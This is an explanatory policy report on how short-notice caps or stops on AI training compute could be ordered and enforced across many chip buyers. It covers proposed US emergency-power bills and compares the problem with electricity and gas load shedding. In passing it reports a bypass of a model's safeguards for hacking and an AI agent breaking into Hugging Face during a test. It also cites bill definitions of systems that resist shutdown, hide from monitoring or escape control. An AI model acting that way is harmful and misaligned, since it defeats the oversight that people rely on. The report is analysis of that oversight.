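# Enforcing short-notice compute limits on AI training across many independent buyers

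## What is a short-notice compute limit?

A short-notice compute limit is an order, given hours or days ahead, that caps or stops specified AI computing for a fixed period. Compute means the processing that AI chips do. Most people who propose such limits want a way to hold back the development of more capable AI models while companies or governments deal with a danger. The limits are hard to enforce mainly because they have to bind many organisations at once, and each gains by carrying on while its rivals stop.

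### Chips, operations and training runs

AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common, and Google and Amazon design their own. A single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures speed, and people often confuse the two. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's speed corresponds to the reading on the speedometer. An order can limit either the amount of compute or the speed, with quite different results.

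Cloud companies rent by the chip-hour, or one chip for one hour. Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires the chips' actual speed, which is well below their rated speed. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 380 to 430 trillion useful operations per second for each Nvidia H100 chip that trained its largest Llama 3 model, roughly 40% of the rated maximum. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts pretraining on the newer B300 at 21% of its rated 2,250 trillion, or about 470 trillion. At these speeds, an order written in rated FLOP would count a B300 chip-hour as more than twice an H100 chip-hour, while an order written in useful FLOP would count it as only slightly more.

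Developers use these chips in stages. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs for customers or the company's own staff. A single answer takes very little compute, but a popular model gives so many that together they can use more compute than its training did.

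Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate attempts before they can be scored, so a good part of the training is inference.

During a long run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which it can resume. Meta saved up to 4 gigabytes per chip each time so that it would lose little work if hardware failed. Checkpoints also make a temporary limit practical, because a stopped run can continue from the last one instead of starting over.

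Developers use their chips for more than training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. The split can also change quickly. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. An order that stops one activity therefore frees chips for the others, unless it covers those too.

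### Who holds the chips

In this report, a buyer is any organisation that controls AI compute for its own use, whether it owns, leases or rents the chips. A compute provider operates data centres and rents chips to buyers. Many companies are both. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also counts a company that supplies only its own AI division as a provider, so that the company cannot avoid a rule by labelling the use internal.

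Buyers hold compute in four main ways. Some developers, such as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI labs, have their own data centres or belong to a parent company that does. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost none of the hardware they use and rent it on contracts that run for years. Ordinary cloud customers rent smaller amounts for shorter times. Finally, some customers rent from a reseller. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how Microsoft acquires capacity from smaller specialist clouds and rents it out under its own name, which puts two companies between the user and the data centre.

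Leases can be more complicated. Anthropic leases one set of Google-designed chips for five years from AI XPV Platform. Epoch AI describes AI XPV Platform as a company created just for that deal, to borrow the money, buy the racks and collect the rent. An order addressed to the owner of those racks would therefore go to a financing company, not to Anthropic.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Use of AI compute is spread more widely than ownership. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers in December 2025, in H100-equivalents, which count each chip as a number of Nvidia H100s based on its rated speed.

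| Developer | Compute used, median (90% range) | How it holds the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Share of its parent's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Share of its parent's fleet, plus rented capacity |
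| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own data centres |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working total at that date at around 16 million, though it is quite uncertain how many delivered chips were already running. By these estimates, the five developers used a little under 40%. The rest belongs to smaller developers, companies that run openly available models, and systems largely unrelated to frontier AI, such as those that choose social media posts and advertisements. An order to the five alone would leave most AI chips unaffected, although much of the work on those chips is work that nobody wants to stop.

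These holdings can shift within weeks, so any list of who controls which chips needs frequent updating. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in the Colossus data centres, which had until then served SpaceX's own AI division. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026).

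Control can also be partial. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may be unable to redirect the chips running its models to research. The order has to specify whether these chips count towards the developer's limit or the cloud company's.

### A threshold, two caps and a stop

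Public discussion tends to use "compute limit" for several different rules. The most familiar is a threshold above which a developer must report the training run, test the model or accept inspection, and may then carry on. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using training compute as "a filter and a trigger" for further scrutiny. Such a threshold does not slow training by itself, but it covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

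Thresholds in FLOP can also be used to ban training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with two thresholds. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), the treaty would require declaration, approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP and forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

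A compute limit can cap the rate of use, measured in FLOP per second or, more crudely, in chips running at once, or it can cap the total amount of work a buyer may do. Anthony Aguirre proposes one of each in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025): 10²⁷ FLOP for training any one model, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. At the speeds Meta reported, the second figure is about 250,000 H100s. Aguirre's total applies to a model over its whole development. A short-notice order would more naturally set a total for a fixed period, such as the next fourteen days, and the buyer could use the allowance early or late in that period.

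A full stop sets the permitted amount of some activity to zero, though data centres can keep running for other purposes. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, which leaves nothing for training. A softer version sets the minimum at 70%. Such a minimum is an inference floor, and it caps training indirectly by limiting the compute left over. Its effect depends on how much of its compute a company already sells. Gan cites one frontier lab that, according to its 2026 accounts, put at least 73% of its compute spending towards uses other than serving paying customers. That lab would have to more than double the share it sells to meet the 70% floor. Because a floor limits a proportion, the training it permits grows as the company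 adds chips, which would matter over a year but hardly matters over two weeks.

### A 29-day training run

A buyer with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second (within the range Meta reported), would do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 29 days, and would pass the draft treaty's prohibition line after seven hours. The result is not very sensitive to the chip. Meta's slowest and fastest figures give 30 and 27 days, and the B300s in the *Beam Model Technical Report* would give between 24 and 25.

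The table shows the day the run finishes if a fourteen-day order arrives, ignoring time lost to saving and restarting.

| Fourteen-day order | Begins after day 10 | Begins after day 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No order | Day 29 | Day 29 |
| Total capped at half of normal use | Day 36 | Day 29 |
| Rate capped at half | Day 36 | Day 33 |
| Full stop | Day 43 | Day 43 |

A stop delays any unfinished run by the full length of the stop. A fourteen-day cap at half the normal rate delays a run by seven days if at least seven days of full-speed work remain. If less work remains, the delay is shorter because the run finishes before the cap ends. In general, if a run has *W* days of full-speed work left and is capped at a fraction *r* of its normal rate for *D* days, the delay is (1 − *r*)*D* when *W* is at least *rD*, and *W*(1 − *r*)/*r* otherwise.

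The cap on the total is the weakest of the three against a run near its end. A cap of half the normal use over fourteen days still allows seven days' worth. The run needs only four, so the buyer can continue at full speed and finish on time. A regulator could not use this kind of cap to hold back a particular model in its last week of training.

The table also assumes that the buyer has no other chips. A fleet of 100,000 H100s is about 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If a buyer stopped the run from day 10 to day 24, then resumed it with twice as many chips, and the run went twice as fast, it would finish between day 33 and day 34, less than five days later than without the stop.

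### What the order has to fix

An order imposing a short-notice compute limit must specify what it covers, how much notice it gives, how large the cut is, how long it lasts and what condition would lift it. The FRONTIER Act (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require an emergency order to name the developer and models, the restrictions, a timeline for compliance and the criteria for lifting the order. But each order would apply to a single developer, so the bill does not need a rule for dividing a cut among many developers.

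A limit's scope is the set of buyers, chips and workloads it covers. The word "training" needs a definition, because the usual estimates of training compute count only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which would include many buyers who could never attempt a run like the one above.

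Notice gives a buyer time to save its work and warn its customers, but also time to rush its training before the limit starts. Three days at full speed adds another 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the example run. Size needs a baseline, because half of a buyer's rated capacity, half of last month's use and half of its planned use may be very different amounts. A buyer with half its chips idle could meet a limit of half its rated capacity without switching anything off. Duration sets the length of the delay, as the table shows. The condition for release may be a date or an event, such as a completed safety test. If it is an event, the buyer can't plan around the end of the order.

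### From order to penalty

A limit holds only if five steps work in sequence. First, an authority with the legal power to do so orders the cut. It then divides the cut among the buyers, since halving the total could mean halving every buyer's compute or stopping some buyers completely. Next, the buyer, its cloud provider or a control in the chip carries out the cut, and an inspector measures whether use fell. If it didn't, a penalty has to outweigh what the buyer gained by continuing. That gain is large. In the example, a buyer who ignores a fourteen-day stop uses 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly half of a whole training run, while its rivals wait.

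Electricity and gas networks are a useful comparison because their operators have long had to cut demand at short notice across many separate customers, each with a meter and a reason to keep consuming. The operators have had to find working answers at all five steps, and they have records of what customers did. The main difference is that a power shortage has physical effects that operators can detect. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, instruments register the drop within seconds, and equipment starts to shut off automatically if nobody acts. A compute limit is a policy choice that nothing physical enforces. If one buyer ignores the limit, that buyer's chips keep working normally, and the other buyers may never find out.

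## Who is calling for such limits, and what law could impose one?

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project, which quotes the request, takes this to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built. The signatories asked for the means to slow development, leaving the decision to use them for later.

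Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further. In a September essay he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he set out five principles for legislation. One would set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help, and another would pace the frontier as a whole. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are large, and he thinks developers can build it safely. A cap that slows training fits this position better than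 a full stop, even one of two weeks.

In December the advocacy group Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. A permanent ban needs a different kind of law from a limit that someone can impose for a fortnight and then lift.

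President Trump is the most important opponent of such limits. He has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, which he regards as vital to global competition and the stock market. He encourages companies to police themselves. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a direct commercial stake because Nvidia sells the chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of Huang who sits on the committee that questioned him on December 3, says he opposes meaningful federal regulation of Nvidia's business. In September, Huang and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits.

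Most of Congress is somewhere in between. According to AP, the leading proposals are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Some members also want companies to keep a "kill switch". None of these would cap computing across the industry.

### The China objection

The most common objection to a domestic limit is that it binds only domestic companies. If American developers stop for two weeks and Chinese developers don't, the Americans lose two weeks of their lead. Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is a version of this argument.

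The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and they would learn less from weaker models. They can also steal American algorithms and finished models, which would be less advanced if American companies slowed down.

The group also illustrates the benefit with a numerical example. At full speed, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation that required each company to keep its assessed risk below a ceiling could reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the ceiling would average roughly 1% per company per month.

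These figures are illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. The figures also concern a lasting system of risk assessment, so they can't be used to estimate what a two-week cap would achieve. The reply gives a good reason to expect Chinese developers to slow down somewhat, but the figures don't show by how much, and the amount could be small.

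The objection is weaker for a short limit than for a long one. Even if Chinese developers lose no time, a single fourteen-day stop sets American developers back only about two weeks, though the delay grows each time the government renews the order. The AI Futures Project would tighten the rules if China adopted similar regulation and relax them if China sped up.

### The June 2026 order

The US government has already shown it can shut off an AI model at very short notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around its safeguards that let it perform hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse, and Amazon's chief executive contacted the administration. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to the model, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency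 Pod*.

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, because American law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more restricted model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, relying on press reports, puts the notice at "as little as ninety minutes". Mondaq's *License To Model*, a legal briefing, also gives 90 minutes.

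Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. The order's effect was therefore much broader than its wording. Two weeks later Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days after the order. According to the Commerce Secretary's letter, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

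People still disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic argued that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. The government did not publish the evidence or criteria it had used.

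The episode is a useful precedent for a compute limit mainly because of its speed, since one letter to one company took a product offline within hours. But the order controlled who could use the models, and no public account of it mentions a limit on training. Withdrawing a popular model also frees the chips that were running it, and Anthropic could have used them to train its next model.

The Bureau could use the same power on many buyers by sending similar letters to several companies, as it did to Nvidia and AMD in 2022 when it restricted chip sales to China. But the letters can control only exports, and an American company that trains a model on American chips with American staff isn't exporting anything. A ban on access by foreign employees would probably slow a company's research, though the amount would be unpredictable and would vary between companies.

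Even applying export controls to a hosted model is legally uncertain. Export law developed to cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but a model's files can stay in the United States while people abroad use it over the internet. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the authority as broad at first glance but unsettled in practice.

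The administration's other instrument is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2 told agencies to design a framework under which developers could share advanced models with the government before release. An article in Just Security argues that the President could not have made this a compulsory licence without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. The administration has not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, says outsiders therefore cannot be sure which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Either way, it concerns models that are nearly ready for release and does not provide a way to reduce computing.

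The AI Futures Project claims that the government could already make American companies pace their work with little setup time. That may be right logistically, but the legal authority to do it is much harder to find.

### Powers in the EU and the UK

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. If the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU, it can also ask the provider to take measures to reduce that risk. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

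These requests go to the provider of a particular model, and the strongest concern its sale and use. A developer could take the model off the European market and continue training its successor elsewhere. A measure to reduce risk might affect further training of the same model, but the Act gives the Commission no express power to cap compute for one company or many.

In November 2025 the UK government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would regulate larger data centres. It would also let a minister direct regulated organisations to act against a threat to their computer systems that endangers national security. This power is unusual because it would apply to the data centre itself, so one direction might affect the chips of dozens of buyers. The bill is meant to protect networks from compromise, so a minister might be able to use the power if hackers or a runaway AI system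 had taken over a data centre. It would be much harder to justify using it to slow an ordinary training run on systems working as their owner intended.

### Two bills in the House

In the United States, two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026 would create an explicit emergency power over AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers emergency orders in section 8. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917). The table compares the bills as introduced.

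| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Training | Yes, as "development" | Not mentioned |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit given |
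| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then federal district court | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court |
| Duty to prepare | No specific duty to be able to shut down | Companies must keep the ability to stop or shut down a system |
| Verification | None in section 8 | Audit, system data, inspection or other forensic review |
| Maximum fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

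The triggers differ in timing as well as severity. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act on a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model's help with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon, a model's cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

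The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold, but it applies only after an incident has happened outside structured testing. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage is enough if the AI system's behaviour was unintended. An incident also qualifies, even if nobody is hurt, if a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The company has up to 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, so unless the department hears of it some other way, it might not be able to use its emergency power for two weeks.

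The exception for testing could matter. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so it isn't clear that the bill would have covered it.

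### Does either bill reach training?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, in whole or in part. The bill doesn't define development, but it would be strange if the word excluded training. An order would also apply by default to later versions that the company makes by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Section 8 never mentions compute, but the power to restrict any part of development seems wide enough to let the Secretary order a company to halve the number of chips used to train a named model.

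The bill may not cover unfinished models. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a run might not pass that threshold until it is nearly over. The example run in the previous section, at exactly 10²⁶, would never pass it. The drafters do seem to have considered unfinished runs, since they count a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of such a model. But a company that received an order on day 10 of a run could still argue in court that its model was not yet a frontier model.

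A more practical weakness is that the order restricts models rather than chips. If Commerce suspends training of model A, the order also covers any later model that the company trains in substantial part on A's outputs or internal data. It does not cover an unrelated model B unless the Secretary names that too, so the company can move A's chips to B the same day.

The Kill Switch Act is harder to interpret. Its text doesn't mention training. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which "may include" stopping inference, cutting off users or shutting the system down. Elsewhere, the bill lists reducing "compute allocation" among the measures the department must consider when it writes rules about what companies should be technically able to do.

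The department could probably order a company to use less compute for a system that is already running. The words "may include" leave the list open, and the compute provision shows that the drafters had throttling in mind. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also describes a power to order a "slow down or shutdown".

The bill gives the government no clear power to limit the training of a new model. It covers AI systems "developed" with more than $100 million worth of computing, and every action it lists concerns a system that already exists. The government would have to argue that an open-ended phrase covers an activity the bill never mentions. American courts have become sceptical of agencies that claim large economic powers from vague wording, and a power over training would be large. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception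 because it depends on inference. An order to stop all inference by a covered model would interrupt that stage of its training, but pretraining of its successor could continue.

### How quickly an order could start and end

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and be heard, but the bill sets no minimum period for this, and the Secretary could skip it if the danger is too close. The order would take effect when the company receives it, and could require the company to comply within days, within hours or immediately.

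The company has ten days to request a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by day 40. A provisional order ends on day 45, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must replace the provisional order with a final order based on a full written finding. A final order lasts up to 90 days, so the restriction can run until day 135 before the first renewal. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

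A 14-day limit would fit inside the provisional stage. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final order has replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary stopped a company's training for two weeks and then let the order end, a court might never consider whether the evidence had justified it. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. The company can apply to have the order lifted, but the Secretary has 14 days to answer, which is too long to help against a 14-day order.

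A company gets a first answer faster under the Kill Switch Act. It has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who must respond within five days, and no response counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The petition doesn't suspend the order. But the bill sets no end date for the order and no test for when the Secretary must lift it, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to lift an order once its stated conditions are satisfied or the danger has passed.

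The Kill Switch Act is clearly better at ensuring that an order is carried out and checked. Companies would have to build the ability to shut down in advance, under rules due 90 days after the bill became law. After an order, the company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would have to verify this itself. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent requirements. The act would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent assessors with access to their records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The assessors would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. They would be well placed to check whether training had stopped, but section 8 doesn't require them to do so.

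A person who wilfully breaks a FRONTIER Act order risks up to ten years in prison, while the Kill Switch Act has only civil penalties. The Kill Switch Act also excuses a violation that is minor or caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That may be reasonable for permanent duties, but a company under a fourteen-day order could violate it for the full two weeks, blame a technical defect, and still correct it in time.

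### One developer or many?

Neither bill lets the government announce a cut and apply it to the whole industry.

Before making a FRONTIER Act order final, the Secretary of Commerce must find that the named developer's own work presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could serve orders on five companies on the same day if it had evidence against each, but it could not stop four careful companies just to keep them from overtaking a fifth whose model was dangerous. A general limit is meant to do that, because the fifth company has much less reason to resist if its rivals have stopped too.

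An order binds the company it names, that company's affiliates, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts together with the company in the suspended work. A cloud provider that received a copy and kept renting out chips for the forbidden training would probably be bound, and could be fined. This helps when developers rent most of their chips, but the order still reaches only people connected to the company it names.

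An order under the Kill Switch Act would also apply only to "the covered entity at issue". The Act covers only companies that offer the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so a well-funded laboratory that trained large models only for its own use would not be covered. The Act's preparation rules, however, would apply to every covered company at once. If those rules required each company to be able to throttle its compute, much of what a general limit needs would already be in place, and Congress would only need to add the power to impose the limit on everyone.

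The FRONTIER Act would make that addition harder. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8 of the Act or another law that expressly referred to it. On those grounds, they could not repeat the June order or impose an industry-wide compute limit under a statute that did not mention section 8. The Act might also disable parts of the Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills unchanged. It would not affect limits imposed for other reasons, such as an electricity shortage.

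One argument for general limits is unrelated to competition. The AI Futures Project notes that a slowdown based on compute applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes. Orders against named developers lack that protection. In March 2026, three months before the export order, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. An order against Anthropic alone was therefore bound to look political to some people, whatever the evidence behind it. The FRONTIER Act's written findings and hearings would reduce this problem. The Atlantic Council recommends similar safeguards, including public criteria, a written finding delivered to Congress within 48 hours, and emergency orders that expire after 30 days unless new evidence supports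 renewal.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The Kill Switch Act is in the Homeland Security Committee and had 12 cosponsors by late October, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post in November, and he wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

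The FRONTIER Act is likely to change before it returns. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter AI laws, which the original would override. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. It also reports that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Trahan had not yet released the bill text, so it isn't known whether section 8 will still require a separate finding for each developer.

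Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If Trump vetoed a compute limit, its supporters would need the votes of about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

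## How do electricity and gas operators share out a shortfall?

Electricity and gas operators can already order a cut across many customers at once, under rules that everyone knows beforehand. Neither House bill would create that kind of power. The two industries make cuts differently, mostly because of physics. Electricity operators have whole neighbourhoods disconnected and spread the loss roughly in proportion to use. Gas operators mostly tell customers to stop using gas, starting with the largest, and rely on contracts, charges and the law to enforce this.

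### Seconds for electricity, hours for gas

A power grid stores very little energy, so generators must produce electricity as customers use it. In a shortage, the extra energy comes from the generators' spinning motion. This slows them down and lowers the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) in North America. Running too slowly can damage generators, so protective equipment disconnects them, which makes the shortage worse. An uncorrected shortage can black out a whole grid within minutes.

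Gas shortfalls develop more slowly than electricity shortfalls because pipelines hold a store of gas under pressure, known as linepack. If customers take out more than suppliers put in, the pressure drops gradually, which usually gives operators hours to respond. Operators can also pack in extra gas before a cold spell. According to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by the US energy regulator FERC and NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, this stored gas is one reason falling gas production did not always affect power stations immediately.

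Restoring supply is much harder for gas than for electricity. A utility can reconnect a street's electricity by closing a switch. If gas pressure fails in a neighbourhood, the flames in boilers and cookers go out, and gas that returns later can leak unburnt into homes. Engineers therefore have to visit each home to close its valve before they refill the pipes, then go back to restore the supply and relight the appliances. To avoid this, gas operators cut factories and power stations long before homes. Electricity operators can switch a street off for an hour without much danger, so homes take a share of the cut.

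### The electricity ladder

Operators start with voluntary measures. They appeal to the public to use less, and wholesale prices rise, which encourages generators to run and some large users to cut back. Most households pay a fixed rate, so they don't notice the rise. Operators then turn to customers who have agreed to reductions in advance. Some of these customers are paid to use less when the operator asks, an arrangement called demand response. Others pay less for interruptible service, which the contract allows the operator to cut. Operators resort to load shedding only after these steps. This means disconnecting customers with firm service, who pay for a supply that should fail only in an emergency.

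North American grid operators use the same three Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) levels, so that neighbouring operators know how serious a shortage is. The table combines NERC's definitions with the triggers used in 2021 by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. "Reserves" here means capacity that can respond to a fall in frequency. It is measured in megawatts (MW), and a large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 MW.

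| Alert | Meaning | Trigger in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | All available generation is in use | Reserves below 2,300 MW |
| EEA 2 | Operators are managing demand | Reserves below 1,750 MW, or frequency that stays below 59.91 Hz |
| EEA 3 | Firm cuts are imminent or under way | Reserves below 1,430 MW |

Each operator sets its own actions for each level. MISO runs the grid in much of the central United States. For EEA 2, its *Operating Procedures* (2022) list demand management, reserves, emergency purchases, public appeals and preparation for firm cuts. At EEA 3, the operator starts rolling outages. An operator can skip levels if conditions worsen quickly.

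The ladder can give customers a lot of notice or very little. On Sunday, February 14, 2021, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid north of Texas, warned its utilities at 9:27 a.m. that EEA 1 would begin at 5 a.m. the next day. It ordered its first firm cut just after noon on Monday, more than 26 hours after the warning. In Texas, overnight between Sunday and Monday, the first firm cut came 65 minutes after EEA 1.

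If operators are too slow, under-frequency relays disconnect circuits automatically, typically within half a second, when frequency falls past a set point. In Texas, customers who contracted to be cut off still go first, at 59.7 Hz, and they can supply up to 60% of the 2,300 MW reserve. Relays on ordinary circuits have to disconnect at least 5% of total demand on the grid at 59.3 Hz, 15% at 58.9 Hz and 25% at 58.5 Hz.

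### Dividing a cut among utilities

The grid operator gives each local utility a share of the cut, and the utility chooses which circuits lose power. Shares are usually pro rata, meaning in proportion to load. If the operator needs a cut of *C*, and utility *i* accounts for *Lᵢ* of a total load *L*, the utility has to shed *C* × *Lᵢ*/*L*.

The Texas figures illustrate the rule. According to the US Department of Energy's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021), firm cuts in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, came to 4,966 MW and affected 1.39 million customers. That is 24.8% of the 20,000 MW ERCOT was shedding at the peak. At the same share, the Houston area would have to cut 248 MW under a 1,000 MW order and about 870 MW under a 3,500 MW order.

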